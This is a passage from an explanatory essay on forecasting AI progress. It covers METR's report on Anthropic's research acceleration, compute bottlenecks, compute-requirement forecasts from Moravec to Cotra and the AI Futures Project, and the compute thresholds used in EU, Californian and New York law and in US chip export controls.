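To find out what the new methods are worth without more compute, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is

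(2.5×10^25) / 10^25 = 2.5

Compute grows only threefold between the two models, so this inflates the gain less than a thousandfold increase would. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress roughly this way, every few months or every year, and concludes that the correction is small.

A small correction can still matter, because several estimates of r are close to 1. The fall from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the logarithmic growth rate by about a quarter. If the same correction applied to the published estimates, Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models would fall to about 1.4, and Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07 would fall to about 0.8.

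The actual correction could be larger. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach and colleagues' results as efficiency growing 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. An explosion on existing chips would happen at the frontier's present scale, so efficiency should grow faster than the small-scale rate. But some of the frontier growth came from using old ideas in ever larger runs, and that source of growth would stop. Companies could measure the difference by running Davidson's comparison on their own models.

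### What happened when Anthropic's researchers sped up

METR's autumn 2026 report on Anthropic gives some evidence of what happens when research labour speeds up a lot. Its main estimate is a 1.9-fold acceleration compared with the 19 months before October 2025, which would mean about two years' worth of progress in one. Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

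Even a modest acceleration was more than some experts had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check it.

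Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the strongest bottleneck views, which hold that faster labour makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. But he says it doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears somewhat later, which he always considered more plausible. He adds that it doesn't show how quickly methods would improve if developers could no longer train at new scales, where some ideas first become useful. He therefore changed his view of compute bottlenecks only slightly.

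The production function shows why. Cotra reasoned that software progress must have sped up two- to threefold for overall progress to double. Suppose that it sped up 2.5-fold, that γ is 0.5, and that faster labour was the only cause. If ρ is −1, this is impossible, because software progress could at most double. Labour must have sped up 11-fold if ρ is −0.4, 8-fold if ρ is −0.2, and 6-fold if ρ is 0. Anthropic's staff estimated about twelvefold, but such informal estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The evidence therefore can't distinguish a ρ of −0.4, which implies a ceiling of about six times the present pace, from a ρ of 0, which implies no ceiling.

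Growth in experiment compute may also have sped up. Lorica notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but experiment compute is separate from training compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, a sensible company increases their experiment compute by the same factor. Labour then accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and compute for 45%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI accounts for 44% of Anthropic's acceleration instead of METR's 80%, and extra experiment compute accounts for 36%.

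This assumes that Anthropic could get more compute without paying more for each additional chip. That is probably false, because the company would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. According to Barlark, AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

If Tadepalli is right, even the strongest bottleneck view could still be true, because progress could double with a σ near zero if labour and experiments both sped up enough. METR's forecast that experiment compute won't be a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months would also fit that view, since Anthropic expects to keep adding chips. An Anthropic researcher told METR that writing code no longer held them up, but that ideas and compute still did.

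### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues bring these pieces together in a model of the whole feedback loop. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Each quantity is the percentage change in one variable when another changes by 1%. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

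They estimate that the real figure has been about 9% a point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its engineers reported a fourfold boost from AI in 2026, which is 9% a point when spread over those 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold boost. Even 9% is probably too high, since the engineers may have overestimated their gains and their labour is only one input to research. If labour contributes half of research effort, a fourfold boost to labour only doubles the effort, which is about 4% a point.

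Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They published the calculation in September, before METR's report. Anthropic's staff have since reported much larger gains, although the company's models have also improved.

Passing the threshold once wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because the response can weaken as AI labour becomes abundant, at a rate that depends on σ. With γ at 0.5 and 1,000 times today's labour, doubling the labour would speed up research by 41% if ρ is 0, but by only 4% if ρ is −0.4. Progress could also come in spurts if AI improves only some parts of the training process. Suppose two steps each take half the compute of a training run, and AI researchers cut the compute for one of them almost to zero. Training becomes nearly twice as efficient, then stops improving until they make progress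 on the other step.

OpenAI's use of its chips suggests that labour isn't yet abundant. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If OpenAI saw no value in more labour, it would have kept those chips for experiments. But the starting share could have been tiny, and OpenAI may stop shifting chips once its AI researchers have more ideas than it can test.

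### How to measure σ

If companies published how much compute they used for experiments each year, Whitfill and Wu could replace their assumption of one-third with real data. Those figures would also show whether Tadepalli is right about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. They still wouldn't isolate σ, because companies change their staffing, chips and goals at the same time. Anthropic has proposed that leading companies publish how they allocate compute, and has released a snapshot of its own figures.

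A company could estimate σ, which measures how easily labour can substitute for compute in research, by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and measuring how much each team improved a model. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate it. Cunningham and colleagues note that such an experiment would be expensive with human researchers, and suggest using AI labour instead. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both.

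Small changes in labour would reveal little about ρ, however. With γ at 0.5, doubling a team's labour speeds up research 1.41-fold if ρ is 0 and 1.38-fold if ρ is −0.4. No manager could notice that difference, and a trial would need an enormous number of teams to detect it. But with 100 times the labour, research goes 10 times as fast if ρ is 0, 6 times if it is −0.2, and about 4 times if it is −0.4. A company couldn't hire enough human researchers for such a test, though it could run 100 times as many AI agents for some teams as for others.

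The teams would need enough time to reorganise their work around the extra labour, or the trial would underestimate σ. To test whether near-frontier experiments are necessary, the company could give all the teams the same total compute but let only some use it for large runs. It would then try every team's best method in a full-size training run. If the teams restricted to small experiments did nearly as well as the others, Whitfill and Wu's estimate of zero would be hard to defend.

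## Turning a compute requirement into a forecast date

Nobody has run those trials, but forecasters still have to give dates. Since the 1980s, many have estimated how much effective compute a system would need, projected how fast effective compute will grow, and forecast the year when the projection reaches the requirement.

### How the method works

If growth is steady, the wait is

years = log(R / C) / log(p × m)

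R is the compute required, and C is the compute used in the largest training run so far. Each year, physical compute grows by a factor of p and the efficiency of methods by a factor of m. Because m covers only improvements from today onwards, R must be the compute a developer would need with today's methods.

Suppose the largest run so far took 10^27 FLOP, and physical compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year.

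| Requirement (FLOP) | Years if both keep growing | Years if physical compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 10^33 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 10^36 | 9.4 | 18.9 |

The first and last requirements differ by a factor of a million, but with both kinds of growth the dates are only 6.3 years apart. If effective compute doubled every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law (the long-run trend in the number of transistors on a chip), the dates would be 40 years apart. The faster effective compute grows, the less the forecast date depends on the requirement.

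The last column is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that methods would improve just as fast without bigger training runs. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues give for small-scale training, even the 10^30 requirement would take 17 years to meet. But AI that speeds up research would raise m.

The method also gives only the year when someone could have enough compute. It doesn't show that anyone will know how to build superintelligence with it.

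### Forecasts from the speed of the brain

The first forecasters of this kind compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The same year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029, and he has kept to it. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

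In a 1998 essay, "How Long Before Superintelligence?", the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second. He expected computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. The fastest supercomputers passed 10^14 in 2005 and 10^17 in 2018, as he expected, but human-level AI did not arrive in either year. A computer that matches the brain's speed would still need decades to do as much computation as a person does while growing up, and nobody knew how to write the software. Bostrom had allowed some time for the software and made a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the century, so his forecast could still come true.

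The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, at least compared with other predictions at the time. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates look much better now than they did ten years ago. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and people remember these forecasters partly because their dates now look plausible.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, shifted the question from how much compute it takes to run a brain-like system to how much it takes to train one. Her report forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander describes her method in *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra estimated how much computation the brain does, then how much it would take to train a neural network that does as much. She adjusted for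 better methods and projected when someone could afford the training.

The second step was the hardest, so she used six comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What sets the training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does while a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
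| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation done by all animals with neurons, up to modern humans | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for requirements that none of the anchors captured. The horizon matters a lot because the network has to run for the whole period before it gets feedback to learn from. If feedback comes after an hour instead of a second, each round of feedback takes 3,600 times as much compute.

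The lifetime anchor starts from about 10^24 FLOP and the evolution anchor from about 10^41 FLOP. The median of the weighted mixture was about 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods, and the median date was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, because she had come to think that AI able to automate research would be enough and that developers could train it with fairly short feedback loops.

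*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, concludes that Cotra's premises were impressively accurate but her date was about twenty years too late. In a passage that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, he explains that she was close on how much companies would spend and how much compute a dollar would buy, but she expected methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%.

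A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Getting from GPT-3's 3×10^23 FLOP in 2020 to 10^35 in 2050 takes average growth of about 2.4-fold a year. If methods contribute a factor of 1.3, everything else contributes 1.86. Raising the methods factor to 3 increases total growth to 5.6-fold a year and moves the crossing date from 2050 to 2035. Growth in Cotra's own projection wasn't constant, so the exact year means little, but this one error could easily account for most of the delay.

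Alexander traces the low figure to a single study of progress in image recognition, which appears to be the OpenAI study that Ngo mentioned to Yudkowsky. But that study's 44-fold gain in seven years is about 72% a year, and Cotra chose a rate well below that. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed the final date in advance, and that if the figure for methods had been higher, some other number would have been changed to keep the result respectable. There is no good way to test this, but the same concern applies to any forecast with many adjustable inputs, including those that now give much earlier dates.

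### Yudkowsky's critique and the replies

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the amount of computation used by the brain, or by evolution, is almost useless for estimating what an AI would need, because the AI would use its computation completely differently. Moravec had made the same kind of comparison and got the wrong date. Yudkowsky also expected new methods to replace the ones Cotra had based her calculation on, so her requirement would describe a system nobody would ever build.

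Holden Karnofsky, then Cotra's colleague, replied that the report was most useful as a rough upper limit. He argued that if even wasteful methods would be affordable within decades, people should take the possibility seriously. Alexander later defended the report in part. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Yudkowsky's point still holds, because averaging several guesses doesn't help if none of them is informative. It adds that estimating the requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra's estimate was seriously wrong.

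It is too early to be sure of that. Suppose that in 2027 a developer uses 10^28 FLOP to train an AI that can replace human researchers. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, they are about 2,200 times as efficient, and the same run would have taken about 2×10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods. Cotra's median would then be about 4,500 times too high, although 2×10^31 lies well within the range her anchors cover. At the 2.4-fold annual growth her forecast implied, that error would put her date off by about ten years, compared with about fifteen for her error about how fast methods improve.

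### Adding automation and investment

Cotra's method treats AI as arriving all at once, with no effect on progress before then. In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model in which AI gradually takes over work and speeds up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he started from about 10^24 FLOP for GPT-4 (later estimates were higher) and used Cotra's figure of 10^35 FLOP for an AI that can do every job. The requirement for an AI that can do 20% of jobs must be somewhere between the two.

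Davidson's central guess was that going from 20% to 100% would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew at a steady ninefold a year, that would take 4.2 years. In his model, AI does more and more of the chip and software research along the way, so the step takes about three years.

With the settings he chose, the model predicted human-level AI around 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that compute has since grown, and methods have improved, faster than he expected, and that his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer data. The requirement stayed the same, so faster progress alone brought the date forward by about a decade.

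Epoch AI's *GATE* calculates how much money people will invest in AI. As effective compute grows, AI can do more kinds of work and more digital workers can run. The extra output pays for more chips and research, which increase effective compute further. The model also includes limits on energy and makes building quickly more expensive than building gradually. With its median settings, human-level AI arrives in 2034.

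That date depends on some generous assumptions. In the model, a planner sets investment to maximise the value of everyone's future consumption. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much AI will pay off. Real investors are less certain, and users can choose to include that uncertainty in an optional version. *GATE* also leaves out data shortages and assumes that better methods are equally valuable at every scale. If the largest improvements work only in large runs, a chip shortage would delay the date by more than it does in the model.

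### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model still uses effective compute, but it sets the requirement by extrapolating what AI systems can do rather than by comparison with the brain. The original version used METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that models can complete, as its measure of capability.

In the model, compute used for training multiplies the value of better software, and compute used for experiments helps produce that software. Research also depends on coding and on "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In most of the simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards human-level AI.

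The first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary too. After that, the outcome depends on whether better research taste alone can keep progress accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. With the median settings it can't, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. Some runs reach superintelligence within months, while in others progress slows until more chips arrive.

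The dates have moved a long way within a year:

| Published | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Eli Lifland | Automated coder: median mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder: median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher: likely during 2027 |

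The April figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the last two come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The November forecast also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will at least match top experts at virtually all intellectual work before 2028. The August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

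METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the yearly gain in Anthropic's combined test score rose from about 15 points to about 29 after October 2025. Lifland and colleagues combined that 1.9-fold acceleration with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of it, and concluded that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

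In the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler projections gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The February date comes from the small, unusually fast share of simulations that fit the new evidence, not from the model's ordinary forecast. The authors are still trying to work out why the other simulations were too slow. The date also depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. Using Tadepalli's 44% instead of METR's 80% would lower AI's own effect from 1.7-fold to about 1.4-fold. According to the news report, METR thought other factors probably mattered when the acceleration began.

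### A forecast without a compute requirement

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also published a forecast that needs no figure for compute. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months = d × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers, and d is the number of months in which uplift minus 1 doubles. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and d at five months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months and gives a date of about May 2028.

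Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest believable value for today's uplift. The figure comes from a METR study that probably underestimated the uplift. Starting there adds almost two years and moves the date to about April 2030. As with compute, growth is fast enough that a large disagreement about the starting point changes the date fairly little. The doubling time matters more over a long gap, and the evidence for it comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own gains.

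The forecast also depends indirectly on compute. Uplift grew while companies were adding chips quickly, and it could grow more slowly if they stopped. A chip shortage could therefore make both this forecast and the time-horizon forecast too early, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

Forecasts of recent AI progress have mostly been too slow. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. But he notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or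 economic output so far. And 18 months of unusually fast progress would make almost any cautious forecaster look bad, so the record is weak evidence about the next ten years.

### How long compute can keep growing

Every forecast that uses compute needs an estimate of how long compute can keep growing. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips now grows about 2.5-fold a year. The share of that stock used by the largest training run therefore doubles every year.

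The figures from earlier sections give a rough date for when the largest training runs must stop growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips. At a third of peak speed, all the AI chips in the world at the start of 2026 could have done about 9×10^28 FLOP in 100 days. A run on the trend line from Grok 4 would have taken about 1.1×10^27 FLOP, or one seventy-seventh of that. If the largest runs and the chip stock both stayed on trend, a single run would occupy a tenth of the world's AI chips for 100 days by the end of 2028, and all of them by 2032. Developers also need chips for experiments and customers, and rivals own most of the stock. Unless chip production speeds up, growth in the largest runs will probably have to slow around the end of the decade to about the growth rate of the chip stock.

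Power and money would not necessarily prevent the run at the end of 2028. It would need about fifteen times the capacity of Colossus 2 and, with present chips, would draw about 19 gigawatts. That is less than 2% of American generating capacity, though securing that much power for one developer within two years would be hard. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year from half a billion dollars for a run like Grok 4's, this run would cost about $38 billion. By 2032, the same growth would bring the cost of a run to about $2.4 trillion, more than twice what all companies now invest in AI each year.

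A slowdown in compute growth delays the forecast date much more for high requirements than for low ones. In the invented example, suppose physical compute grows threefold a year for three years and 1.5-fold a year after that, while methods keep improving threefold a year.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Years with steady growth | Years with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 10^33 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
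| 10^36 | 9.4 | 12.4 |

This is one reason Lifland's December forecast was so lopsided, with five years between the 10% date and the median, and more than fifty between the median and the 90% date. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that compute and staff grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the later part of the forecast over more years.

The group expects limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. Because it projected slower growth in compute and staff, its December 2025 forecast put automated coding about a year later than its earlier model had. Counting experiment compute as an input added about another year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that events had moved at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late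 2027 and mid-2029, but they expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it unless AI sped up the research. The slowdown could come later than they thought. In August their colleague Brendan Halstead wrote that he expected more investment in AI than he had in December, and that the model's projections didn't yet reflect this.

### How each view changes the date

If superintelligence takes very large amounts of compute, its arrival date depends mainly on the supply of compute. It could arrive soon if developers can afford large enough runs by about 2030. If the requirement is much higher, each year of slowing chip growth lengthens the wait. The chance of superintelligence in any given year would therefore be highest while compute is growing fastest, and would fall if that period ended without it.

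If existing chips are enough once AI does the research, the date of the first good automated researcher matters most. Suppose such a researcher takes 10^30 FLOP and superintelligence takes 10^36. At the ordinary ninefold annual growth, superintelligence would arrive 6.3 years after the researcher. If automation made software progress ten times as fast, the gap would be about 15 months, even with no new chips. If diminishing returns or a shortage of experiments soon slowed the research, developers would have to wait for more chips. The range of dates for superintelligence is therefore wide even when forecasters agree on the date for automated research.

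On the small-computer view, the crossing date is almost useless for forecasting, because the world passed the requirement years ago. The forecast depends instead on how long it takes someone to find the algorithm. If researchers have a 5% chance of finding it each year, the median wait is 13.5 years, and there is a 21% chance that they still won't have it after 30. Growth in compute might raise the yearly chance by allowing more experiments, and AI that helps with research might raise it too, but trends in chips don't show by how much.

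This widens the forecast in both directions only for someone who also shares Byrnes's belief that language models will never reach superintelligence. For that person, rapid progress in language models is no longer strong evidence that superintelligence is near, and the date could be decades away. For anyone else, the undiscovered algorithm is a second route, which can only make the expected date earlier. If the algorithm is discovered late, superintelligence could also arrive more suddenly. Kokotajlo has suggested that if human-level AI takes a long time to arrive, the chips built up in the meantime could make the step to superintelligence extremely fast.

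## Laws and export controls that use compute to single out powerful AI

The European Union, California and New York have laws that place extra duties on developers who use more than a set amount of compute to train a model. The United States also restricts who can buy or rent fast AI chips. How long these rules can work depends on how much compute superintelligence needs, which forecasters still disagree about.

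### Why regulators count chips

Governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, and outsiders can't tell who has a copy. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues point out that a large AI project is easy to detect because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can also count chips and keep them from particular buyers. The supply chain is very concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines that print their finest features. A few governments acting together can therefore influence the world's supply.

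Compute also gives regulators early notice. A developer has to plan a large training run, so it knows roughly how many FLOP will be needed before the run starts, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until the model exists.

These advantages disappear when a project needs few chips. Nobody could hide Colossus 2, but the ten H100s that Byrnes expects researchers to use for a brain-like system draw about as much power as three or four electric kettles.

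### Training thresholds in law

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and regulators presume it has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model with 10^11 parameters trained on 2×10^13 tokens would take 1.2×10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, and must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

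The count is cumulative and includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training text. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate it from the model, with a formula like 6 × N × D, or from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the fraction of peak speed they reached.

A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. The Commission can also change the threshold as methods and hardware improve.

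The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. But the Commission can already enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

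California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

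The figure of 10^26 comes from an order that President Biden issued in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that size, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Rule | Threshold for training compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
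| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US order of 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |

Grok 4, trained with about 5×10^26 FLOP, exceeds every threshold in the table. GPT-4, trained with about 2×10^25 FLOP, exceeds the European threshold and the old American threshold for biological data, though the latter didn't apply to it. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, a group of influential scholars has also proposed compute thresholds for China.

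Congress could still override the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year block on state AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress has passed neither proposal. Trump has also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

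The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House in September doesn't use compute to decide which models it covers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page voluntary pact with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promise to monitor their models' abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes these commitments, and none mentions an amount of compute. A company that hasn't signed has no duties under the accord, however large its training runs. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*,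 note that the text leaves open turning these steps into law later.

### Export controls on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The original rules covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was about as fast as an H100 at low-precision arithmetic but exchanged data more slowly. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by basing the limits on processing speed and chip area. The new limits even covered the RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate. Nvidia then sold a slightly slower version of the card in China.

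The main measure is now total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

The United States loosened its controls on direct chip sales to China in January 2026. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed that it would refuse a licence. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States,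 and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

Controls on Chinese companies abroad became tighter. These companies already needed a licence to buy advanced chips for their foreign offices and data centres, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May. But they could still rent the same chips from someone else's data centre, in Malaysia for example. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this too. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. There is an exception for recommendation systems of the kind used by online shops and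 social media. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which the bureau fears that chips will be diverted, but it exempts American companies there if they meet reporting requirements.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the limit as a combined TPP of 12 million:

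12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

At a third of their peak speed, 750 H100s would do about 4×10^24 FLOP in 100 days, roughly a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to train a fairly large model. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one, so a company could probably rent more by using unconnected sites. Such sites would be awkward to use for one large training run but would work well for many small experiments.

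Enforcement has been imperfect. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is more than the computing hardware at Colossus 2 draws. But the November rule does affect what companies do. The same summary reports that it has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business.

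### How well compute tracks risk

In 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, published a widely cited critique of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data or methods can make a small model stronger than an older, larger one. Compute also doesn't show what a model is for. A system that designs viruses could be dangerous at a size where a chatbot would be harmless, which is presumably why the 2023 order had a separate threshold for biological data.

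*Training Compute Thresholds* (Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, 2024) treats a compute threshold as a first filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely. It says compute alone isn't enough and should be supplemented with tests of a model's abilities, so its case doesn't depend on compute being a perfect measure of risk.

Using the compute threshold as a filter works well for harmless models above it. Testing such a model costs its developer some money, and regulators can then leave it alone. The filter works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because it is useful only if it rarely misses them. The Commission can designate a smaller model, but it first has to learn that the model is dangerous. California's law gives regulators no such power.

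Reinforcement learning makes compute thresholds more likely to miss powerful models. The European and Californian rules both count the compute it uses, but it can add a lot of ability for very little compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said it spent $294,000 on the reinforcement learning that turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1. For one of Magic's models, this stage took about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining. At that rate, a model pretrained with 9×10^24 FLOP would still be below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after reinforcement learning.

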